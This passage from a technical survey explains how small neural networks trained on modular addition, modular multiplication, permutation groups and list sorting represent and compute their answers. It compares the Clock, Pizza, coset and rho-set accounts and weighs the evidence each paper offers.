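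The estimate depends on the step size, the noise level, the strength of the pull and the length of the walk. Cullen and colleagues used three walks of 600 recorded steps for each estimate and the same settings in all runs. They treat the absolute values as uncertain and rely only on comparisons made with the same settings. Even these comparisons need some care partway through training, because the LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, which the weights may not have reached.

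Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tuned the settings separately for each experiment, with step sizes that differed by a factor of 300. In two of the experiments, the theoretical local learning coefficient (LLC) was known. For linear networks with a narrow middle layer of width $r$, it is $100r - 0.5r^2$. The curve fitted to the estimates was $87.3r - 0.43r^2$, which has the right shape but is about 13 per cent too low. For polynomials, the LLC should be about half the degree, and the estimates were again too low.

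Lakkapragada attributes the shortfall for polynomials to the restricted range of inputs, which would let different coefficients produce the same function. That can't be right as stated, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. A more likely reason is that high powers of numbers below 1 are tiny, so large changes in some coefficients barely affect the loss. The highest degrees also had more coefficients than the 500 training examples could determine.

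Lakkapragada also tested whether free energy could predict the length of the delay between memorising and generalising. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The delay was only weakly related to the change in free energy. The idea came from chemistry, where a reaction's speed depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, not simply on the difference in energy between them. Lakkapragada leaves estimating such a barrier in a neural network to future work.

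## Addition again: do different networks learn the same algorithm?

Nanda and colleagues concluded that all their networks that generalised with weight decay used some version of the Clock algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change to the transformer can lead it to learn a different method, which they call Pizza.

They trained one-layer transformers on 80 per cent of the addition table modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In another, they fixed every attention weight at 1, so the heads could only add the two numbers' vectors together. Both networks got every sum right and arranged the numbers in circles. The ordinary network behaved as the Clock algorithm predicts. The Clock multiplies a wave in $a$ by a wave in $b$, which heads with fixed weights cannot do, so the second network used sums instead.

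### Averaging two points on a circle

Let $\alpha = wa$ and $\beta = wb$ be the angles of the two numbers at some frequency. The point halfway between them has the coordinates

$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\Big).$$

The part in large brackets is a point on the circle at half the total angle. The factor in front moves it towards the centre, or through the centre to the other side. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line. On a 12-hour clock, 2 + 4, 1 + 5 and 8 + 10 all make 6. The first two midpoints lie towards three o'clock and the third towards nine. So each answer has two opposite slices of the disc, which give the algorithm its name.

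To score the answers, the network has to double the half-angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Absolute values do both, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is never more than about 0.17 away from $\cos 2t$. Subtracting the size of the midpoint's second coordinate from the size of its first gives approximately

$$\big|\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\big|\cos(\alpha+\beta).$$

The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The output weights then combine the two results with $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$, as in the Clock, and the score of answer $c$ is

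$$\big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first makes the scores weaker the further apart the two numbers lie on the circle.

### Pairs on opposite sides

Two numbers exactly opposite each other have their midpoint at the centre, where all the slices meet. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 therefore have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, so the formula still ranks the right answer first. For nearly opposite pairs, however, the right answer scores so little above the next one that approximation errors can change the ranking.

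Using several frequencies solves most of the problem, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency are usually closer at another. The network with fixed attention relied mainly on frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The table shows the first factor of the formula at each of these frequencies, for four differences between the inputs.

| Difference $a-b$ | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
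| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

For 26 + 0, frequency 17 contributes almost nothing, but the other two frequencies still favour the right answer. Sums such as 10 + 0 depend almost entirely on one frequency.

Zhong and colleagues checked this by deleting all but one circle from the embedding. Accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and to zero for some values of $a-b$. With three circles it was 91.4 per cent, though the paper also gives 99.7 per cent for the three main ones. In the network with ordinary attention, accuracy with one circle did not depend on $a-b$, and accuracy with three circles was 100 per cent.

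The embedding also held a fainter circle at twice each main frequency. Doubling the frequency brings opposite numbers together, so the second circle helps most with the pairs that the main circle handles worst. The second circle needs no absolute values, because the midpoint between two numbers on it already has the angle $\alpha+\beta$, apart from a sign that the output weights can reverse. Removing these extra circles from the trained network lowered accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suspect that they help early in training and that weight decay later makes them redundant.

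### Tests for telling Clock from Pizza

With one circle kept, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits. The Clock formula still explained about 75 per cent, because the two formulas differ in only one factor. A fairly good fit to the Clock formula is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the Clock algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues devised two further tests. *Distance irrelevance* compares how much the correct answer's logit varies among input pairs with the same $a-b$ to how much it varies over all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference between the inputs determines the logit, as in Pizza, and higher otherwise. *Gradient symmetricity* measures whether a small change to the first number's embedding affects a logit in the same way as the same change to the second number's. It does in Pizza, which uses only the sum of the embeddings,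 but not in the Clock, which multiplies them, so the effect of changing one number depends on the other.

| Network | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attention | 0.17 | 99.4% |
| Ordinary attention | 0.85 | 33.4% |

The second test is less informative than it appears from these numbers, because the design largely ensures nearly equal gradients: fixed attention passes on the sum of the two embeddings, plus a direct copy of the second. Zhong and colleagues treat distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of Pizza and use the gradients mainly to rule out the Clock.

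### Stronger attention, wider networks

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed ordinary and fixed attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly fixed attention tended to learn Pizza, and those with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn Clock. In wider networks, the switch from Pizza to Clock happened at a higher share of ordinary attention. This trend suggested that a wide enough network might learn Pizza even with fully ordinary attention, so the team trained such networks at width 1,024. After several tries, one passed both tests for Pizza.

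"The Clock and the Pizza" suggests that width helps the linear layers more than attention, because a head still gives each position a single weight however long the vectors are. Some networks may also mix the two algorithms, with some circles using one and some the other. In one network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

These comparisons leave out most of the networks. Among transformers that solved the task, only 34 per cent of those with one layer, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

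### What the neurons compute in Pizza

The formula with absolute values is the simplest version of Pizza, and trained networks use a more elaborate one. In one network without attention, 44 neurons worked on a single circle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues argue in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that earlier studies had not really explained this layer of neurons. Nanda and colleagues had not shown how the neurons produce logits of the required form, and Zhong and colleagues had run the layer on every possible input, which yields a description as long as the behaviour it describes.

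Yip and colleagues' alternative is that the layer computes a numerical integral. Suppose a neuron measures how far the midpoint lies in some direction $\phi$. With $r = \cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}$ and $t = \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$, its input is $r\cos(t-\phi)$. If its output weight is $\cos 2\phi$, and there is one such neuron for every direction, their total is

$$\int_0^{2\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(r\cos(t-\phi)\big)\cos 2\phi\;d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\,|r|\cos 2t.$$

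Apart from the constant, this is exactly $|\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}|\cos(\alpha+\beta)$. A real layer has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral by a sum over them. Eight neurons at intervals of 45 degrees reproduce the formulas with absolute values, and the peak of the resulting wave is about 18 per cent too high. With sixteen neurons, the error is about 4 per cent.

The weights that Zhong and colleagues published for the 44 neurons fit this account well. A neuron's output weight roughly follows a wave in $2\phi$, where $\phi$ is the neuron's input direction. He and colleagues found the same doubling in their networks without attention.

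### Why waves appear at all

The Clock and Pizza algorithms both represent numbers as waves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement of numbers as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, although many of Zhong and colleagues' networks did not fit it. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues offer a reason for this arrangement in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023).

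A network's margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score, on the input where that gap is smallest and with the overall size of the weights held fixed. Morwani and colleagues studied networks with one layer of neurons that square their inputs. They proved that when such a network has the largest possible margin, each neuron uses a single frequency and the neurons together cover every frequency. Lyu and colleagues' work on late training suggests that small weight decay pushes networks towards large margins.

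A short calculation shows why a neuron should keep to one frequency. If its input weights are $u(a)$ and $v(b)$, squaring their sum produces the product $u(a)v(b)$. With output weights $w(c)$, its total contribution to the right answers is proportional to

$$\sum_{a,b} u(a)\,v(b)\,w(a+b).$$

When the lists $u$, $v$ and $w$ are written as mixtures of waves, the terms that combine different frequencies cancel. This leaves one term for each frequency, the product of its strengths in the three lists. The squares of the strengths in each list must add up to a fixed total, say 1. A neuron that uses only one frequency therefore scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, while one that uses four equally has a strength of ½ at each and scores 4 × ⅛ = ½.

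Covering all frequencies then keeps any wrong answer from coming close, as in the earlier example modulo 7.

The theorem explains the waves better than it explains how many frequencies a transformer uses. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues report that networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding do use all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus. Adding a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and they do not know why.

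### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken and colleagues also argue that all these networks, including Clock and Pizza, share one abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Mathematicians call such evenly spaced lists cosets.

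The theorem needs a modulus with factors, but 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce *approximate cosets*, which are runs of neighbouring numbers on the circle for a given frequency. At frequency 17 modulo 59, neighbours differ by 7, because 17 × 7 is one more than a multiple of 59. A neuron tuned to this frequency might respond to 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14, among others. At frequency 3, neighbours differ by 20, so the groups are different. Each frequency raises the scores of a group of answers, and the right answer is the one that belongs to every group.

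Their proposed algorithm uses random frequencies, whose number is proportional to the logarithm of the modulus, and gives each frequency neurons that pick out approximate cosets containing the answer. The neurons can do this in different ways, just as two programs can search a network of roads in the same order while storing their lists differently.

They tested the idea on transformers and attention-free networks with one to four layers. In the first layer, the input to nearly every neuron was close to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ at the same frequency. In a wide range of settings, the networks stayed perfectly accurate when neurons were replaced with fitted waves, although the fits for later transformer layers also had to include waves in $a+b$. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

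A theorem supports this growth. Suppose each answer's score is a sum of $m$ cosines with random frequencies. With probability at least one half, the right answer leads every other by more than $0.1m$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n}{\ln(10\pi)-1}.$$

Four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113, and twelve for a modulus of one million. But the theorem uses the Clock's score, which lacks the factor that weakens some pairs in Pizza.

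The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem is looser than the name suggests. A remainder modulo 7 can't identify a number modulo 91 on its own, but a single frequency modulo 59 gives every answer its own position. More frequencies increase the margin but aren't needed to tell the answers apart. McCracken and colleagues also prove that neurons respond only to approximate cosets, but they note that any wave would satisfy their theorem, so it adds little once the waves are known. Their best evidence for a closer link comes from modulus 66, where networks learned frequencies that correspond to exact cosets more often than other frequencies, though many networks learned only one such frequency alongside others without exact cosets.

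### Discs and doughnuts

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that transformers with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention use the same algorithm, and that the Clock, though possible in theory, does not arise naturally.

They group the neurons that share a frequency and treat their inputs as the coordinates of a point, one point for each pair of numbers. If each neuron's input is $\cos(\alpha+\phi_L)+\cos(\beta+\phi_R)$, the shape that the points form depends on the shifts. When $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are equal, the input becomes

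$$(\cos\alpha+\cos\beta)\cos\phi-(\sin\alpha+\sin\beta)\sin\phi.$$

Only the two sums in brackets vary with the pair. They are the coordinates of Pizza's vector sum, so the points lie in a disc. When the shifts are unrelated, the points' positions depend on all four waves separately, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces the Clock's circle, where a pair's position depends only on $a+b$.

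In a Clock network and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, two dimensions captured over 99 per cent of the variation within a frequency group, as expected of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. With either kind of attention, these pairs lay mostly close to $a=b$, which indicates equal shifts. On a statistical measure of distance, networks with the two kinds of attention differed by only 0.034, while each differed by 0.17 to 0.20 from networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, which formed a torus. Counts of the holes in each shape, over 100 seeds per design and depth, gave similar results.

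### Where the two sides disagree

Part of the dispute is factual. If the Clock does not arise in practice, networks with ordinary attention should not rely on products of waves formed before the neurons act. Nanda and colleagues found two attention heads that produce such products. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who call attention a weak non-linearity, acknowledge that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention receive them too.

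Their results on Zhong and colleagues' tests also separate the two designs more than their conclusion suggests. The distance between ordinary and fixed attention was 0.775 on gradient symmetricity, which they label a very strong difference, and 0.21 on distance irrelevance. Individual networks overlap, so neither test classifies every one correctly, but the groups still differ.

Multiplication is clearer in a different kind of model. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and the model had to draw the letter for the sum of two others. The model grokked, and its attention layer used four main frequencies. At the input to the next layer, products of waves had largely replaced waves in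 a single number, with the signs that the angle-addition identities require. This is the same multiplication as in the Clock, but in an architecture that neither side of the dispute had examined.

The claim that the Clock does not occur naturally is therefore too strong. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that many transformers described as Clocks feed their neurons mostly sums, with products contributing less. The 99 per cent figure does not show that the products are unimportant, because a small share of the variation can still affect the logits. Better evidence is that networks stayed accurate when fitted waves replaced their neurons, though accuracy does not measure how much the margins shrank.

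The rest of the dispute is about what counts as one algorithm. Zhong and colleagues use the word for the calculation at a single frequency, while McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network. Both can be right, since two networks may combine frequencies in the same way but do the calculation at each frequency differently. McCracken and colleagues place the solution they say networks share at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves. Clock and Pizza differ at Marr's algorithmic level, which concerns how the system solves it.

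The geometric argument involves a similar choice. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the disc and the torus as one family because flattening the torus gives the disc. But flattening discards information, because opposite pairs that are separate on the torus move to the centre of the disc, where their sums are hard to tell apart.

Which description is more useful depends on the prediction. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* uses the shared account to predict how small, deliberate changes to the embeddings can make a network fail, and finds that efficient attacks target the frequencies the network uses. That prediction can be made without knowing whether the network is a Clock or a Pizza. The distinction is needed to predict which sums will fail when only one circle is left, because a Pizza fails on nearly opposite pairs and a Clock does not.

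## Modular multiplication and permutations

Clock and Pizza both place numbers around a circle, which suits addition. To find out whether similar algorithms solve other tasks, researchers have trained small networks on other groups. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The way a longer calculation is bracketed must not affect its result, one element (the identity) must leave every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity.

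The numbers 1 to 6 form a group under multiplication modulo 7. The identity is 1, and 3 is the inverse of 5 because 3 × 5 = 15, which is 1 modulo 7. The six ways of reordering three cards also form a group, but here the order of the steps matters. Swapping the first two cards of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. Below, $ab$ means doing $b$ first, then $a$.

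A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to every element $g$, so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements:

$$\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab).$$

For clock addition, the matrices are rotations. For three cards, if A, B and C are the corners of an equilateral triangle, every reordering is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. A smaller representation, called the sign, assigns 1 to reorderings made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. Each finite group has finitely many irreducible representations, which correspond to the frequencies in addition.

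### Multiplication with the numbers in another order

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* examined one-layer transformers that had grokked multiplication modulo 97. Models trained on addition had a few strong frequencies in their embeddings, but in the multiplication models all frequencies were about equally strong, mostly as cosines. The researchers did not try to write down the algorithm the models had learned.

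A transformer trained on addition grokked multiplication sooner than one trained from scratch when all its weights were frozen except the embedding and output matrix, which were trained on multiplication. Reusing the embedding from addition instead made learning harder. This suggests that the two tasks share a calculation but need the numbers arranged differently. The test is not very reliable, though, since a frozen transformer trained on subtraction could not even relearn subtraction.

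Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that the earlier analysis looked for waves with the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, every non-zero number is a power of 3.

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. Multiplying 4 by 5 amounts to adding their logarithms, which are also 4 and 5. The powers repeat every six steps, so the sum, 9, reduces to 3 modulo 6. The answer is $3^3$, which is 6 modulo 7, matching 4 × 5 = 20 = 6 modulo 7. The same renaming turns division into subtraction, and it lets a network multiply with an algorithm for addition.

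Nguyen trained the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues on products of the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113, where the powers of 3 again give every number. When Nguyen sorted the rows of the embedding by logarithm, the frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56 stood out, whereas none did in the usual order. With the numbers sorted by logarithm, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85 per cent of their activity at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order.

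A classical result on Gauss sums explains why the earlier picture looked so dense. The cosine and sine of one frequency in logarithmic order, taken together, have the same strength at every frequency in the usual order, so a network with only a few frequencies appears to use them all. The bias towards cosines may have a similar cause, because even frequencies in logarithmic order become pure cosines and odd ones become pure sines, and three of the four frequencies in Nguyen's network were even.

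This is strong evidence about how the network arranges numbers, but weaker evidence about how it calculates with them. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both begin with a few waves, so a sparse embedding doesn't distinguish them, and Nguyen reports no ablations. Ablating frequency 47 would be easy to interpret. The waves at frequencies 2, 8 and 56 have the same value for a number and its negative, so without frequency 47 the network should be unable to distinguish the right answer from its negative.

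Nguyen found sparse patterns for ten primes from 59 to 113. For modulus 113, the patterns appeared in about 80 per cent of seeds. Nguyen calls the mechanism universal but does not explain the remaining seeds.

### Permutations as matrices

Logarithms can turn multiplication into addition because the order of the factors doesn't matter. Reorderings, or permutations, allow no such shortcut. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm that would work for any finite group. The network converts its inputs to the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

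$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1}).$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $c^{-1}$ is the inverse of $c$. If $c$ is the right answer, $abc^{-1}$ is the identity, which has the largest trace. In the triangle representation, the trace is 2 for the identity, 0 for a swap and −1 for a rotation of all three cards. For clock addition, the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the Fourier algorithm is a special case.

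The main network had 128 ReLU neurons, no attention, and a separate embedding for each input. It learned to combine the 120 reorderings of five cards, relying mainly on two representations, the sign and the standard representation. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices to treat the reorderings as symmetries of a four-dimensional counterpart of the triangle, just as the reorderings of three cards can be treated as symmetries of a triangle.

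Chughtai and colleagues compared each part of the network with the proposed algorithm:

- The traces of the two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with this approximation lowered the test loss by 70 per cent.
- The two representations accounted for almost all of both embeddings, which used only 17 dimensions out of a possible 120.
- Of the 128 neurons, 7 responded only to the sign and 119 only to the standard representation. The other 2 were always off.
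- Removing the neurons' information about $\rho(ab)$ in the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with 4.8 for guessing. Removing their information about $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ separately made no difference.

The results show that the network depends on these representations, but they are weaker evidence about how it multiplies, because Chughtai and colleagues did not work out how the neurons produce $\rho(ab)$. Terms in $\rho(ab)$ made up only 11 per cent of the variance in the neurons devoted to the standard representation.

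The representations a network learned depended on the seed. Across 50 seeds, the sign and standard representations were the most common. Another 4 × 4 representation and two 5 × 5 ones appeared less often, and the 6 × 6 one never did. Some networks learned 5 × 5 representations, and the two 4 × 4 ones were not equally common, although Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer smaller matrices. They call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share a family of solutions, and against strong universality, in which all networks learn the same one.

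### Permutations as cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six. They reached a different conclusion after noticing that the input to a typical neuron took only a few distinct values.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. For three cards, the reorderings that leave the last card in place give ABC and BAC, and they form a subgroup because combining them never moves the last card. Doing one of these two first and then some fixed reordering always sends card C to the same place. This divides the six reorderings into three equal blocks, called cosets:

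- C stays last: ABC, BAC
- C moves to the middle: ACB, BCA
- C moves to the front: CAB, CBA

Doing the fixed reordering first gives blocks that share a last card instead: ABC and BAC, ACB and CAB, BCA and CBA. These are also cosets. Mathematicians call the two kinds left and right cosets.

Suppose there are five cards. In the product $ab$, the reordering $b$ acts first and moves the card in place 1 to some place. The reordering $a$ then moves the card in some place to place 5. So $ab$ moves the card in place 1 to place 5 exactly when these two places are the same.

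A neuron can check this by giving the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Its input is the value of the place from which $a$ fills place 5, minus the value of the place where $b$ puts card 1. If the places match, the values cancel and the neuron stays off. If $b$ moves card 1 to place 3 and $a$ fills place 5 from place 1, the input is 4 − 0 = 4 and the neuron fires. Its output weights then lower the logits of all answers that move card 1 to place 5. There are 25 such checks, one for each starting place and destination, and together their results identify the reordering.

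A neuron can output zero whether or not the places match. For example, if $a$ fills place 5 from place 5, the places don't match, but the input is −4 and ReLU turns it into zero. Stander and colleagues suggest that extra neurons with the signs reversed cover these cases.

They found that over 99 per cent of neurons had inputs that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup, usually by a factor of more than a million. Removing the few neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. Reversing the sign of one input reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both had no effect, as expected if the computation depends on whether the inputs cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes a neuron fire for any mismatch, lowered the average loss from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$.

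### What divides the two accounts

Both accounts predict nearly the same logits, so comparing logits cannot easily settle the dispute. In the standard representation, the trace of $abc^{-1}$ is one less than the number of cards that $c$ and the right answer send to the same place. That number of cards equals the number of cosets, out of 25, that contain both permutations. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces the trace without multiplying matrices.

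The evidence from individual neurons is more useful. Their inputs take only a few values, which the matrix account does not predict. Stander and colleagues also found neurons that grouped reorderings by the same subgroup but used different representations in different runs. Under the matrix account, these would be different mechanisms, although the neurons behave alike. Apart from the sign, the researchers found no evidence that the embeddings stored representation matrices or that the neurons multiplied them.

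Some of their other evidence is weaker. Neurons associated with the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81, while those associated with related subgroups had a correlation near zero, even though they often shared a representation. But different entries of a representation's matrices are uncorrelated, so this result is also consistent with the matrix account.

The coset account is also incomplete. A function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several representations, but each neuron used only one, and Stander and colleagues say they cannot explain why.

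### Vectors that change places

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that explains both observations. The 2 × 2 matrices for three cards permute the triangle's corners. The 4 × 4 matrices of the standard representation also permute five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each place. Wu and colleagues call such a collection of vectors a ρ-set.

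A neuron gets its five values by measuring these vectors along a fixed direction $u$. The values come from the matrices of one representation, and there are only five of them because there are only five vectors. Each neuron therefore uses a single representation and is constant on cosets. With one neuron for each pair of vectors $s$ and $t$ in the set $S$, the score of answer $c$ is

$$-\sum_{s,t\in S} \big(s\cdot\rho(c)\,t\big)\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(s\cdot\rho(a)u - u\cdot\rho(b)t\big).$$

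If $t$ stands for place 1 and $s$ for place 5, the ReLU term is the neuron whose output depends on whether $ab$ moves card 1 to place 5. The factor $s\cdot\rho(c)t$ is largest for answers $c$ that move card 1 to place 5, and the minus sign lowers the scores of those answers.

The formula also shows that the network does not need extra neurons with reversed signs. Apart from a term shared by all answers, only the five neurons that match an answer's own moves can lower its score. For the right answer, all five inputs are zero. For a wrong answer, the inputs still add up to zero, because each of the five values appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the values are all different, some inputs are not zero, so at least one must be positive, which lowers the answer's score.

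Suppose $b$ moves card 1 to place 3 and card 2 to place 1, and $a$ then moves them to places 5 and 4. A wrong answer that swaps their destinations involves two neurons, one for "card 1 to place 4" and one for "card 2 to place 5". With the values above, the first has an input of 4 − 0 = 4 and fires, while the second has an input of 0 − 4 = −4 and stays off. One firing neuron is enough to lower the wrong answer's score.

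This argument works only if every neuron uses the same direction $u$, a condition missing from both earlier accounts. The resulting score is similar to the trace, but how much a misplaced card lowers it depends on the values involved.

The new account also explains why the two 4 × 4 representations were not equally common. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has 5 vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The other representation needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons. Ranking the representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set reproduces the order of frequency that Chughtai and colleagues observed.

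### Explanations that pass the same tests

Measuring variance explained and removing parts of the network could not settle the dispute, because largely the same parts mattered under both accounts. The same neurons can belong to one representation and be constant on cosets, so keeping only those neurons preserves performance whichever account is correct.

Targeted interventions provided weaker evidence than one might expect. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not hold, and got results in the same direction. Such a test can refute an explanation, but passing it is strong support only when a rival explanation predicts a different result.

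Wu and colleagues therefore used a more demanding test: whether an explanation could guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than trying all 14,400 inputs. For each of 100 networks trained on five cards, the coset explanation guaranteed no accuracy above 0 per cent. The ρ-set explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input, but guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks.

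An explanation can be correct and still yield a guarantee of zero. The coset account leaves many weights unspecified, so the calculation has to use the worst case for them. Wu and colleagues also had to decide how to turn an informal description into a calculation, and they accept that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

Many of the failures of their own explanation had identifiable causes. In some networks, the direction $u$ varied between neurons. These networks tended to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. Other networks lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the sum with a numerical integral, as Yip and colleagues had found in modular addition. Of the 100 networks, 45 departed from the ρ-set account in one of these ways. Their neurons still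 showed both patterns reported in the earlier papers, so the earlier checks would not have revealed that anything was missing.

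## Sorting lists with one attention layer

A transformer with one attention layer and no MLP can sort short lists, so researchers can read most of its algorithm from two tables per head, the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The disputes about addition and permutations are largely about what the MLP neurons compute, and this model has none.

The network learns from sequences such as [8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8], which contain an unsorted list, a separator token, and the same numbers in ascending order. The network predicts the next token at every position, but only its predictions at SEP and at the sorted 3 and 5 count towards the loss. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the network can't look up the answer.

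### A full sort

At each step, the head attends to the smallest number above the current one and copies it. The QK circuit determines which number the head attends to. In the row for 3, the scores are highest for numbers just above 3, decrease for larger numbers, and are low for 3 and everything below it. In the row for SEP, the scores are highest for small numbers, so the sorted list starts with the smallest. The OV circuit copies the number, and its high entries are along the diagonal, as in the network that picks out the largest number in a list.

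| Current token | Larger numbers in the list | Head attends mostly to | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | (start of the sort) | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5, 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The numbers already in order don't interfere, because none of them is larger than the current number. The network therefore needs only the current number to track its progress.

Softmax divides attention between positions rather than selecting one. Suppose the current number is 3, the list also contains 5 and 8, and scores fall by 1 for each step above the current number. The score of 5 is then 3 higher than the score of 8, so 5 gets 95 per cent of the attention and 8 gets 5 per cent. If the list contained 6 instead of 8, the split would be 73 to 27. The QK circuit therefore separates numbers less sharply when they are close together.

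### One head is enough

Bagiński and Kolly (2023) described this attention pattern in a hackathon entry, *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*. They found it clearest in transformers with one head, while those with more heads developed more complex algorithms.

In the same month, Qi and Zhong trained a one-head network with about 15,000 weights on lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 14. It sorted all 3,003 possible sets correctly, but it had probably seen every set during training, so it could have memorised them. The tables are better evidence against memorisation. They show that the head attended to numbers larger than the current one, roughly favouring the smaller of these, and that each number raised its own logit most.

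The QK table also had a flaw that reflects the training data. The head gave more attention to the current number than to numbers six or more above it. Each list omits only five of the fifteen possible numbers, so neighbours in the sorted list are never more than six apart, and scores beyond that distance make no difference. A gap of six occurs in only nine of the 3,003 possible sets. The network had its highest loss on a list from one of these sets, which contains 0 and every number from 6 to 14.

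### When numbers repeat

The algorithm fails if a list contains the same number twice because after the first 5, for example, it searches only for numbers above 5. Qi and Zhong trained a similar network on lists with repeats and found that it sorted 98.6 per cent of random lists. But when given six 8s and four 9s, it produced seven 8s and three 9s.

A different design did better. This network received only the unsorted list, could attend in both directions, and had to produce the $k$-th smallest number directly at position $k$. It gave nearly equal attention to most of the numbers in the list. Qi and Zhong worked out that its logit for answer $x$ roughly followed

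$$\sum_i \min(0,\,a_i-x) + \big(k-\tfrac12\big)x,$$

where the $a_i$ are the numbers in the list. The OV circuit supplies the sum, and attention to a token at the start of the list, which increases with position, supplies the last term.

For $k=2$ and the list (3, 10), the score rises by 1.5 per step up to 3, by 0.5 per step from 3 to 10, and then falls, so it peaks at 10. For $k=1$ it peaks at 3. Repeated numbers cause no difficulty, since each copy lowers the slope by another 1. In a million extra tests, Qi and Zhong found only two lists that this network sorted wrongly.

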